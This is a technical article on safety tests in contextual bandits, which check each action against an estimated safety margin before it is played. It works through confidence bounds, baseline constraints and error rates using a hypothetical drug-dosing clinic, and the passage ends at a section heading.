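# Safety tests in contextual bandits: checking each action against a safety margin before it is played

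## Choosing actions under a safety limit that must be learned

A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which a system repeatedly sees a situation, picks one of several actions, and observes only that action's result. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The contextual version adds information before each choice that helps identify the best action, such as a patient's medical record or a website visitor's reading history. Some actions may be harmful, and the system may not know in advance which ones. A safety test is a rule that passes or rejects a candidate action in the current situation before the system plays it.

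Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, described the bandit problem round by round for the front page of Yahoo. In each round $t$:

1. The system observes the context $x_t$, a list of numbers describing the visitor and the articles on offer.
2. It picks an action $a_t$, here the article to show, using the results of earlier rounds.
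3. It receives a reward $r_t$, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and updates its estimates.

The reward is noisy. A visitor may ignore an article that suits them or click on one by accident, so a single result is weak evidence about the expected reward $f(x_t, a_t)$, which here is the probability of a click. The system also gets no data on how the visitor would have responded to the articles it did not show. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes playing actions that look worse than the best one, because its estimates may be wrong and only more results can correct them.

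Now suppose a clinic uses such a system to choose drug doses. Each patient is one round. The context is the patient's age, weight and kidney function, the action is the dose, and the reward is the relief of symptoms. After treatment, the clinic also records a safety score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means milder side effects. Its rule is that every patient's expected score must be at least 0.5. Doctors have prescribed the standard dose for years and know that its expected score is 0.7. The clinic has to learn the expected score of every other dose from patients while obeying the rule.

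### The gap

A safety constraint is the requirement that some expected quantity reach a required level. Write $s(x,a)$ for the expected value of that quantity when the system plays action $a$ in context $x$, and $b$ for the required level. The reward-constraint gap, or gap for short, is the difference:

$$g(x,a) = s(x,a) - b.$$

An action is safe in a context when its gap is zero or more, so the same action can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. If a high dose has an expected score of 0.6 in a patient with healthy kidneys, its gap is 0.1. If the same dose has an expected score of 0.4 in a patient with impaired kidneys, its gap is −0.1, and the clinic is not allowed to give it to that patient.

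Researchers have written the constraint in several ways, which can be compared using the gap. The simplest is a minimum on the reward itself. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) requires the expected reward of the chosen action to reach a threshold $b$ with high probability at every stage, so the gap is $f(x,a) - b$. In the paper's motivating example, the reward is a patient's response to a mixture of treatments, which must be maximised while staying above the threshold.

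More often, the safety limit applies to a quantity other than the reward. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) gave each action a reward and a cost, and put a ceiling $\tau$ on the expected cost. The gap is then $\tau$ minus the expected cost. In one of their examples, sending more app notifications may raise engagement, but it also raises the chance that the customer tires of them and opts out. The cost can also be a yes-or-no failure flag. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) point out in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* that the expected value of such a flag is the probability of failure. A ceiling on the expected cost therefore caps the chance of an unsafe event. With several ceilings, the smallest gap determines whether an action is safe.

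A third kind of constraint limits how far the system may fall below a baseline, usually current practice. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) required an expected reward of at least $(1-\alpha)$ times that of the baseline action, where $\alpha$ is the fraction the operator is willing to give up. If the baseline action in context $x$ is $a_0(x)$, the gap is $f(x,a) - (1-\alpha) f(x,a_0(x))$. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to a separate metric at Facebook. They wanted to raise the quality of uploaded videos without making uploads much less reliable than under the existing policy. With a baseline constraint, the required level depends on the context, and the system has to estimate both terms of the gap unless the operator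 already knows how the baseline performs.

When the safety limit is a floor on the reward itself, the most rewarding action meets it whenever any action does, so the limit restricts how the system may learn but not which action it should eventually choose. A ceiling on a separate cost can permanently rule out the most rewarding action. The clinic faces this second case, because the dose that relieves symptoms best may well score below 0.5.

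### Every patient or the average patient

The clinic's rule protects each patient because it is a stagewise constraint, which must hold in every round and not only on average or in total. The main alternative is a limit on a running total. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) described a web company that must never lose more than 10% of its revenue, so its total reward so far must always be at least 90% of what the default website would have earned. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extended this to settings with contexts. Under a running total, gains in good rounds can offset losses in bad ones, which suits a company managing its cash much better than it suits patients.

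Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, give an example with two treatments. The safe treatment has an expected reward of 1/2 and a risk of 0, while the dangerous one has an expected reward of 1 and a risk of 1. If the only limit is that total risk cannot exceed $\alpha$ times the number of patients, the best plan gives the dangerous treatment to a fraction $\alpha$ of them. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 patients, that is 100 people. Choosing the treatment at random does not help, because a policy that picks the dangerous one with probability $\alpha$ has an expected risk of exactly $\alpha$ in every round and still exposes about as many people.

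Daulton and colleagues ran two versions of one algorithm on 1,000 simulated problems with 100 actions each. One version applied the limit to the running total, and the other applied it in every round. For the larger values of $\alpha$, the running-total version ended up breaking the per-round limit more than 40% of the time. The per-round version always kept to the limit, but it hardly moved away from the baseline action and collected far less reward. Much of the research on safety tests is about reducing this loss of reward.

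If every round meets its share of the baseline, the total meets the baseline too, as Khezeli and Bitar note, but a total that meets the baseline can include rounds that fall short. Some medical designs limit only the average. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that keeps the average toxicity over all patients in a trial under a ceiling with high probability. The algorithm starts by giving each dose once, including any that are too toxic, which a stagewise constraint would forbid.

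A second distinction is between expected values and actual outcomes. The clinic's rule applies to the expected score, so a gap of zero or more guarantees safety only on average for patients with the same context. A patient on a safe dose can still have a bad reaction and score 0.3. An average can also hide people whom the treatment consistently harms. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of an intervention that improves the average because it helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Limiting the average is especially inadequate when an action changes the spread of outcomes as well as their mean, as a higher dose may. For this reason, *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) limits the cost that actually occurs.

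### Unsafe until shown safe

The clinic cannot observe a gap directly, so it estimates the gap from the scores of earlier patients, and the estimate may be too high or too low. The safety test is therefore a hypothesis test. Its default hypothesis is that the action is unsafe, $g(x,a) < 0$, and the action passes only if there is strong evidence against that hypothesis, so it fails when there is no data.

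Jin and Egami describe treatment decisions the same way. For each new person, they test the hypothesis that the treatment would leave that person worse off, and they treat only when the evidence against that hypothesis is strong, although they learn from past data and not from a bandit's own choices. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) sets the same burden of proof. It proposes that a learning algorithm return "No Solution Found", leaving the existing solution in place, when the data cannot show that its behaviour meets the constraints. The paper acknowledges that an algorithm that always returned this answer would satisfy the safety requirement but be useless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the rule to language models, withholding a newly trained model unless a confidence bound shows that the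 expected harmfulness of its responses is within the limit. This is a single test of a finished model, whereas a bandit must test each action in each new context, using data that its own earlier choices produced. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) starts from the opposite default and tries each action until a sequential test declares it unsafe.

In practice the test compares the estimated gap with a test threshold, the value that the estimate must reach for the action to pass. The threshold may be fixed or depend on the context and action. Because the estimate is noisy, the test can go wrong in two ways:

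- **False acceptance:** the test passes an action that is unsafe. A patient with impaired kidneys receives the high dose, whose true expected score for that patient is 0.4.
- **False rejection:** the test rejects an action that is safe. A patient with healthy kidneys, for whom the high dose would have an expected score of 0.6, gets the standard dose instead.

For a given amount of data, a higher threshold makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. A false acceptance exposes a patient to a risk that the clinic has decided not to allow, while a false rejection deprives the patient of some relief and the clinic of data on the rejected dose.

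The labels "type I" and "type II" can mislead here because their meaning depends on the default hypothesis. Shen and colleagues call excluding a safe dose a type I error and admitting a toxic one a type II error. If the default is "unsafe", the labels swap. The word "reject" can also confuse, because rejecting the hypothesis that an action is unsafe means allowing the action.

### A safe place to start, and a measure of what safety costs

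At first the clinic has no data, so the test rejects every new dose, but the first patient still needs treatment. Pacchiano and colleagues call it "absolutely necessary" to know one safe action in advance, because their constraint applies from the first round. This action is often current practice, which for the clinic is the standard dose. It need not be the same in every context. Moradipari and colleagues use a baseline policy that supplies a new one each round. Dragazis and Pacchiano don't require a safe action to be known in advance, but only because their model treats a dose of zero as harmless, which effectively builds one in.

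The slack is the gap of the known safe action, which for the clinic is $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. Khezeli and Bitar call it an exploration budget, since it sets how far the learner can depart from the baseline while it has little data. The learner does not need to be given the exact slack. Zhang and colleagues assume only that it is positive and compute a lower bound on it from the results as they arrive.

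Always giving the standard dose would never break the rule. What it would cost is regret, the reward lost over a run of $T$ rounds compared with always playing the best safe action:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ f(x_t, a_t^*) - f(x_t, a_t) \right],$$

where $a_t^*$ is the most rewarding action among those that are safe in context $x_t$. Suppose the standard dose brings an expected relief of 0.5 and the best safe dose 0.6. A clinic that never experiments then loses 0.1 per patient, or 100 over 1,000 patients, and the loss keeps growing at the same rate. A learner that gradually finds the better dose loses less and less per patient.

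Li and colleagues, who had no safety constraint, measured regret against the best action overall. With a constraint, that measure would add to the clinic's regret whenever it followed its own rule and passed up a better but unsafe action, so regret is measured against the best safe action instead. An unsafe action can earn more than the best safe one, which makes its term in the sum negative, so a learner that plays unsafe actions could offset poor choices in other rounds. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) prevents this by counting such rounds as zero and adding up the violations separately.

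### Why ordinary exploration breaks the limit

Standard bandit algorithms keep regret low by trying the actions they have least data on. The method of Li and colleagues is an upper confidence bound algorithm. For each action, it estimates the expected reward, adds a margin for how far off that estimate might be, and plays the action with the largest sum. An action can be chosen because its estimated reward is high or because there is little data on it. This is sensible on a news page, where a bad guess loses only a click.

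In the clinic, choosing the dose with the largest sum of estimated relief and margin goes wrong with the first patient. Suppose the standard dose has an estimate of 0.50 and a margin of 0.02, while a high dose that nobody has tried has an estimate of 0.40 and a margin of 0.50. The sums are 0.52 and 0.90, so the first patient gets the high dose. But there are no results on that dose's side effects either, so the uncertainty that led the algorithm to choose it is also a reason for the safety test to reject it.

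Khezeli and Bitar warn that the usual algorithms, though near-optimal in regret, may violate a stagewise constraint. Wu and colleagues describe a manager who has heard that bandit algorithms experiment "wildly" at first and who sees a chicken-and-egg problem: the system cannot explore because it might lose too much, but it must explore to do well later. A safety test alone does not solve this problem. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) observe that the best safe action may lie outside the set that the learner can currently certify, and the learner then cannot play it, however promising it looks. Their algorithm spends its first rounds on random actions from a small region that is safe whatever the unknown quantities turn out to be, and uses the results to certify more actions. In the clinic, this would mean starting with doses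 close to the standard one. This works only if the learner can use results at one dose to predict those at another, so the test needs a statistical model that links them.

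## How the test is computed for one context and one action

The simplest model that links one dose to another is linear. The clinic turns each combination of a patient and a dose into a short list of numbers, its features, and assumes that the expected safety score is a weighted sum of them. If $z = \phi(x,a)$ is the list of $d$ features for context $x$ and action $a$, and $\theta^*$ is the list of true weights, then

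$$s(x,a) = \theta^{*\top} z = \theta^*_1 z_1 + \dots + \theta^*_d z_d, \qquad g(x,a) = \theta^{*\top} z - b.$$

The weights are the same for every patient and dose, so each result is also evidence about doses that nobody has tried. The calculation represents each action only by its features, so the model in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* also covers problems where the available actions change from round to round.

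Suppose the clinic uses two features. The first is always 1, so its weight is a starting score common to everyone. The second is the patient's exposure to the drug, which is higher with larger doses and with kidneys that clear the drug more slowly. The clinic measures exposure from a fixed reference level, so it can be negative. The high dose has features (1, 0.5) in a patient with healthy kidneys and (1, 1) in a patient with impaired kidneys. The standard dose has features (1, 0.25) in everyone because doctors already adjust it for kidney function. With true weights of (0.8, −0.4), the clinic's expected scores are 0.7 for the standard dose, 0.6 for the high dose with healthy kidneys, and 0.4 for the high dose with impaired kidneys. The clinic does not know these weights and has to estimate them.

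### Estimating the weights

After $t$ rounds the clinic has the features $z_1, \dots, z_t$ of the treatments it gave and the safety scores $y_1, \dots, y_t$ that followed. Regularised least squares picks the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} (y_i - \theta^\top z_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first part measures how badly the weights fit the scores. The second is a penalty on large weights, and because $\lambda$ is positive there is a single answer even before any data arrive. The solution is

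$$\hat\theta = V^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i z_i, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i z_i^\top.$$

The matrix $V$ records which combinations of features the clinic has observed, and how often. Suppose each action has its own feature, equal to 1 when the system plays that action and 0 otherwise. The problem is then an ordinary multi-armed bandit, as Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), and $V$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each action is $\lambda$ plus the number of times the system has played it. When actions share features, $V$ records how much data the clinic has in each direction of feature space.

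Let $\lambda = 1$, and suppose the clinic has tried various doses on 99 patients, whose exposures average zero and whose squared exposures add up to 24. Then $V$ has 100 and 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the estimate is $\hat\theta = (0.8, 0)$, so the data have not yet revealed any effect of exposure on side effects. The estimated gap is

$$\hat g(x,a) = \hat\theta^\top z - b,$$

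which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the high dose in both patients.

This estimate also gives the standard dose a score of 0.8 instead of the known 0.7. Adding the old records of that dose to the fit would help only partly, because they determine just one combination of the weights, $\theta_1 + 0.25\,\theta_2 = 0.7$. Both (0.8, −0.4) and (0.7, 0) satisfy this equation, but the high dose's score in the patient with impaired kidneys is 0.4 with the first pair and 0.7 with the second. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* notes more generally that baseline data may inform only a limited part of the space of weights. Its main algorithm leaves such data out of the fit, mostly to keep the analysis simple.

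### The error bar

The clinic needs to know how far the estimated gap could be from the true one. The error bar is

$$e(x,a) = \beta \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}.$$

The square root depends on the patient, the dose and the data so far. The multiplier $\beta$ is the same for every action in a round. Together they come from a confidence set, a region of weights that contains $\theta^*$ with high probability:

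$$C = \{\theta : (\theta - \hat\theta)^\top V (\theta - \hat\theta) \le \beta^2\}.$$

With two features this is a filled ellipse centred on the estimate, narrow in directions where the clinic has plenty of data and wide where it has little. For any weights $\theta$ in the set, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\lvert\theta^\top z - \hat\theta^\top z\rvert \le \sqrt{(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top V (\theta - \hat\theta)} \, \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z} \le \beta \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}.$$

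Some weights on the edge of the ellipse reach this limit exactly, so the lowest score that any weights in the set give is $\hat\theta^\top z - e(x,a)$. The clinic can compute this closed form, which Garcelon and colleagues also use, without searching the set.

The quantity $1/(z^\top V^{-1} z)$ is roughly an effective sample size. In the multi-armed case it equals $\lambda$ plus the number of times the system has played the action, so the error bar shrinks with the square root of that sum. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) gives the same explanation for its own bound, which is tighter in directions the learner has played more often because the estimate is more accurate there.

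### Two patients with the same estimated gap

The test passes an action if the estimated gap minus the error bar is at least zero. With $\beta = 2$, the calculation for the high dose is:

| | Healthy kidneys | Impaired kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Features $z$ | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Estimated gap | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $z^\top V^{-1} z$ | 1/100 + 0.25/25 = 0.02 | 1/100 + 1/25 = 0.05 |
| Error bar | 2√0.02 = 0.283 | 2√0.05 = 0.447 |
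| Estimated gap minus error bar | 0.017 | −0.147 |
| Result | pass | reject |

The clinic has data equivalent to 50 patients on the first case and 20 on the second. Weights of about (0.71, −0.36) are still consistent with that data, and they would give the high dose a score of only 0.353 for the patient with impaired kidneys.

The true gaps are 0.1 and −0.1, so the test gets both patients right even though the estimate completely misses the harm from exposure. The estimate is an unlucky one, about as wrong as $\beta$ allows, because its second weight is off by 0.4 and $\sqrt{25 \times 0.4^2} = 2$.

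Data on the first kind of patient also narrow the error bar for the second. Each new patient with features (1, 0.5) adds $zz^\top$ to $V$. If the estimate and $\beta$ did not change, 79 more such patients would bring the error bar for the patient with impaired kidneys down to 0.3, and the test would pass the dose. But the estimate would change too. If the new patients' scores averaged the true 0.6, the estimated gap for the patient with impaired kidneys would fall to about 0.12, and the test would still reject the dose. Adding more of these patients could never bring that error bar below 0.141, because they all have the same exposure and their data alone cannot separate the effect of exposure from the starting score.

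### A threshold that varies with context and action

The rule "estimated gap minus error bar is at least zero" is the same as

$$\hat g(x,a) \ge e(x,a).$$

So the test threshold equals the error bar. It is 0.283 for one patient and 0.447 for the other, and it changes as data accumulate.

A fixed threshold, though simpler, cannot separate these two patients, because their estimated gaps are equal. At 0.25 the test passes the high dose for both and exposes the patient with impaired kidneys to a dose that breaks the rule. At 0.35 it rejects the dose for both. To give the same protection as the varying threshold, a fixed one would have to be at least as large as the largest possible error bar. For patients about whom the clinic knows a lot, it could then reject doses that the varying threshold would pass. It would also become larger than necessary as the clinic collected data, since ten times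 as much data of the same kind would cut both error bars to about a third.

One valid fixed threshold comes from the smallest eigenvalue of $V$, which measures how much data the clinic has in its least-observed direction. No error bar can exceed $\beta \lVert z\rVert / \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V)}$, a bound that Amani and colleagues use in their analysis. If exposures lie between −1 and 1, then $\lVert z\rVert$ is at most $\sqrt2$ and the bound is $2 \times 1.414 / 5 = 0.566$. This is larger than either patient's error bar, and with it the high dose fails the test for both. A fixed threshold works nearly as well as individual error bars only when the error bars are all about the same size, as when a system has a few actions, no contexts and equal data on each action.

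Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, replace the test of individual actions with a calculation of how long the learner must explore around the baseline before it can simply play the action that looks best. They work with many related problems at once, under the same per-round floor on the expected reward. The guarantee requires the estimate to be accurate enough for every action the learner might then choose. Their analysis assumes that features are normally distributed and independent across rounds, which they acknowledge is restrictive once the learner has started choosing actions from its estimates.

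### Where β comes from

In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* that the confidence set contains the true weights in every round at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\beta = R \sqrt{2 \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\det V}{\det \lambda I}}\right)} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S.$$

Here $R$ bounds the noise, which is the difference between a patient's actual score and the expected one. Large deviations must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. If the noise always lies in some interval, $R$ can be half the interval's length. $S$ is an upper bound on the length of the true weight vector, $\lVert\theta^*\rVert \le S$. The formula includes $S$ because the penalty $\lambda$ pulls the estimate towards zero, which causes a larger error when the true weights are large. The confidence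 level is $1-\delta$. The ratio of determinants grows with the amount of data and the number of features.

Many papers use a simpler and slightly larger version that shows the dimension directly:

$$\beta = R \sqrt{d \ln\!\left(\frac{1 + tL^2/\lambda}{\delta}\right)} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S,$$

where $L$ is the greatest possible length of a feature vector.

For the clinic, take $R = 0.25$, $S = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.02$. The square root of the ratio of determinants is 50, so the logarithm is $\ln 2500 = 7.82$ and $\beta = 0.25 \times 3.96 + 1 = 1.99$, which the example rounds up to 2. The simpler version gives 2.07. Requiring more confidence raises $\beta$ only slightly, to 2.13 when $\delta$ is cut tenfold.

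The noise bound $R$ matters far more, and the clinic has to supply it along with $S$. If the clinic knows only that scores lie between 0 and 1, it has to use $R = 0.5$. Then $\beta$ is 2.98, the error bar for the patient with healthy kidneys is 0.42, and the test rejects a dose that it passed with the smaller noise bound.

A textbook confidence region for least squares is smaller, but it assumes that the features are fixed in advance. The clinic chooses each dose using earlier scores, so the features depend on past noise. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list several earlier papers that made the mistake of overlooking this dependence, including the news-recommendation paper by Li and colleagues. According to *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026), a radius proportional to $\sqrt d$ would be enough for fixed features, whereas the 2011 radius, which that paper still uses, grows like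 $\sqrt{d \log T}$ over $T$ rounds.

The 2011 result was still a large improvement. An earlier bound by Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues restate it, would put the clinic's $\beta$ at about 31. The error bar for the patient with healthy kidneys would then be 4.4 on a score that runs from 0 to 1, so the test would reject everything. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) keeps the same shape of confidence set but reduces the radius further, starting from a bound on the total squared difference between the true values and the observed results.

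Loose error bars can add a lot of regret. Garcelon and colleagues ran a simulation with a limit on the running total of reward, comparing an ordinary bandit algorithm with two safe versions. One safe version checked the limit using statistical lower bounds, and the other was allowed to use the true expected rewards. The version that used the true expected rewards had almost the same regret as the ordinary algorithm, while the version that used lower bounds had much more. Nearly all the added regret in this experiment therefore came from the bounds, not the limit.

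Pooling data can also shrink $\beta$. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) applies the same test to a network of $N$ agents that must keep their average expected reward above a fraction of a known baseline. The agents exchange results only with their neighbours, over several rounds of messages, until each has a close approximation of the network average. Averaging divides the noise term of $\beta$ by $\sqrt N$, but the remaining approximation error adds a new term, $L/\sqrt\lambda$. With the clinic's figures and four clinics, the noise term in the simpler formula would fall from 1.07 to 0.54, but the new term would add 1.41, so $\beta$ would rise to 2.95. Pooling makes the test less strict only where noise is the main part of the error, as it is with noisier outcomes or many more features.

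### When the required level is itself an estimate

So far the required level has been a known number, 0.5. Suppose the clinic instead used a baseline constraint, which sets the required level at $(1-\alpha)$ times the standard dose's expected score in the same patient, and that expected score was unknown.

One approach is to bound the two doses' scores separately. Moradipari and colleagues pass an action if its lowest plausible reward is at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline action's highest plausible reward, and *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* applies the same comparison to running totals. This is safe, but it can reject actions that are also safe, because the two bounds generally come from different weights in the confidence set. One bound uses weights that are pessimistic about the new dose, the other uses weights that are optimistic about the standard dose, and there may be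 no single set of weights that is both.

The alternative is to test the difference directly. If $z$ and $z_0$ are the features of the new and the standard dose, the gap is

$$\theta^{*\top} z - (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{*\top} z_0 = \theta^{*\top} w, \qquad w = z - (1-\alpha) z_0.$$

The gap is again a weighted sum, so the same test applies with $w$ in place of $z$ and a required level of zero. The action passes if $\hat\theta^\top w \ge \beta\sqrt{w^\top V^{-1} w}$. Research on finding the best action in a linear bandit uses the same approach. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2014) treats the difference between two actions' features as a direction to measure, and the algorithm in *Fully adaptive algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits* (2017) puts an error bar of exactly this form on the estimated difference in reward.

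With $\alpha = 0.2$, the estimate gives both doses a score of 0.8 for the patient with healthy kidneys, so the estimated gap is $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Bounding the two scores separately gives error bars of 0.283 for the new dose and 0.224 for the standard dose. The total is $0.283 + 0.8 \times 0.224 = 0.46$, well above 0.16, so the new dose fails. Bounding the difference directly, with $w = (0.2, 0.3)$, gives an error bar of 0.126, which is below 0.16, so the new dose passes.

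The error bar is so much smaller because the same mistakes affect both predictions. If the clinic has overestimated the starting score by 0.1, both predictions are 0.1 too high, but the difference is only $0.1 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ too high. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the extra exposure, where the two doses differ. By the triangle inequality, the error bar for the difference is never larger than the sum of the separate ones, so the difference test passes every action that the separate bounds pass. In the analysis of Moradipari and colleagues, using separate bounds multiplies the main term in the limit on the number of cautious rounds by $(2-\alpha)^2$. The $2-\alpha$ comes from adding one error bar for the new action to $1-\alpha$ of an error bar for the baseline.

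The cancellation depends on both predictions using the same estimated weights. If the clinic took the standard dose's score from a separate study, the errors in the two scores would be unrelated, and the clinic would have to allow for both.

### Several limits at once

A clinic may also need to protect blood pressure, say, with a second score and a required level of its own. It then estimates one set of weights for each limit. If it records both scores for every patient, $V$ is the same for both, since $V$ depends only on the features. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* stacks the estimated weights into a matrix with one row per limit. An action passes only if it passes every limit:

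$$\min_j \left[\hat g_j(x,a) - e_j(x,a)\right] \ge 0.$$

The clinic has to subtract each error bar before it takes the minimum, because the limit with the smallest estimated gap may not be the one closest to failing. Suppose the high dose has an estimated blood-pressure gap of 0.25 in the patient with healthy kidneys, and blood pressure is less noisy than the side-effect score, with $R = 0.1$. Its $\beta$ is then 1.40 and its error bar 0.197, which leaves a margin of 0.053. The side-effect score has a larger estimated gap, 0.3, but a margin of only 0.017.

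The clinic can keep the overall chance of a failed confidence set at 0.02 by allowing a 0.01 chance for each of the two limits. That raises $\beta$ for the side-effect score from 1.99 to 2.03, and the dose still passes both limits.

### From one test to a set of safe actions

Running the test on every available action gives the estimated safe set, the list from which the system may choose. Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, defines this set through the confidence set: an action belongs to it if the action would be safe under every set of weights that the confidence set contains. Their constraint is a ceiling $\mu^\top B x \le c$, where $x$ here stands for the action's features, $\mu$ for the unknown weights and $B$ for a known matrix. In terms of the estimate $\hat\mu$, an action is in the set if

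$$\hat\mu^\top B x + \beta \sqrt{(Bx)^\top V^{-1} (Bx)} \le c.$$

This is the same test, with $c - \hat\mu^\top B x$ as the estimated gap and $Bx$ as the features. The learner never observes the constrained quantity, but the weights $\mu$ also determine the losses it observes. It therefore estimates $\mu$ from those losses and uses the known matrix $B$ to estimate the constrained quantity. The clinic records a separate safety score, so its case is closer to a variant that Moradipari and colleagues describe, with one confidence set for the reward and another for the safety signal.

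As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, every action in the estimated safe set is safe. From the safe set, Safe-LUCB plays the action with the lowest loss that any weights in the confidence set would allow. It therefore uses the same confidence set for a pessimistic safety test and an optimistic choice of action. The main algorithm of Moradipari and colleagues instead ranks the actions that pass by a random draw of the weights, but its safety test doesn't use a random draw.

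With a short list of actions, the computation is easy, since ten doses require ten tests for each patient. A continuous range of actions is harder because finding the optimistic choice becomes a non-convex problem. For their simulations, Amani and colleagues switched to a confidence set with flat sides, which reduces the search to $2d$ manageable problems but replaces $\beta$ with $\beta\sqrt d$. In the clinic example, that would raise the error bar for the patient with healthy kidneys from 0.283 to 0.4, enough to reject the high dose.

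Some algorithms, such as the one in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, test only the most promising action and play the baseline if it fails. Garcelon and colleagues argue that this wastes opportunities, because a slightly less promising action might pass and still give the learner information. Their version tests every action and plays the most promising one that passes, unless the baseline looks better.

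An action that passes the test in one round can fail it in a later one, even for an identical patient, because new data change the estimate. To prevent this, Amani and colleagues suggest keeping only the weights that have been in every confidence set so far, as *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* does in one of its algorithms. The set of remaining weights can never grow, so once an action has passed, it keeps passing as long as its features and required level stay the same.

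## Error rates: from a single test to every round

With β at 2, the clinic needed an estimated gap of 0.283 before it could give the high dose to the patient with healthy kidneys. A statistician planning a trial of only that dose in that kind of patient, with equally precise data and a 5% error rate, would require a gap of about 0.06. The statistician's margin is smaller because it limits the error rate of a single test, while the clinic's has to limit the chance of an error in any test during the run.

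### A single test

Suppose the clinic picks one kind of patient, one dose and a test threshold $h$ in advance, gives the dose to $n$ such patients, and averages the results. The estimated gap $\hat g$ is then the true gap $g$ plus an error. Assume that the error has a normal distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation is the standard error, $\mathrm{se} = \sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one result. The dose passes when the error is at least $h - g$, so

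$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g-h}{\mathrm{se}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

If the dose is unsafe, passing it is a false acceptance, so this formula gives the false acceptance rate. If the dose is safe, the false rejection rate is the chance that it does not pass, $\Phi((h-g)/\mathrm{se})$.

The unsafe doses most likely to pass are those with gaps just below zero. Their false acceptance rate is almost exactly $\Phi(-h/\mathrm{se})$. To keep this rate to 5%, the clinic sets $h = 1.645\,\mathrm{se}$, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time.

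Now measure gaps in units that make the noise in one result equal to 1. With 100 observations the standard error is 0.1, and the 5% threshold is 0.165. The chances of passing are:

| True gap | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.165 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 16% | 0.4% |
| just below 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 26% |
| 0.165 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 91% |

With a threshold of zero, a dose passes whenever its estimated gap is positive, so a borderline dose passes half the time. The higher threshold of 0.165 fixes that, but safe doses with gaps between 0 and 0.165 then fail more often than they pass. A dose needs a gap of about 0.33, twice the threshold, to pass 95% of the time.

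More data shrink this zone. To limit false acceptances of borderline doses to a rate $\alpha$ and false rejections at a particular gap $g$ to a rate $\beta'$, the clinic needs $h = z_\alpha\,\mathrm{se}$ and $g - h = z_{\beta'}\,\mathrm{se}$, where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. Adding the two equations and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_{\beta'})\,\sigma}{g}\right)^2.$$

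To keep each error rate at 5% with a gap of 0.3, the clinic needs 121 observations, since $(3.29/0.3)^2 = 120.3$. The threshold is then 0.15, half the gap. In the clinic's own units, with noise of 0.25 and a true gap of 0.1 for the high dose in patients with healthy kidneys, the clinic needs 68 patients.

The required sample size grows much faster when the gap shrinks than when the error rate is made stricter. Cutting the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the sample size ninefold, to 1,083. With the gap kept at 0.3, cutting the false acceptance rate fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, only about doubles the sample size, to 250. This slower growth is the main reason a guarantee for a whole run is practical at all.

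### Why the formula does not cover a run

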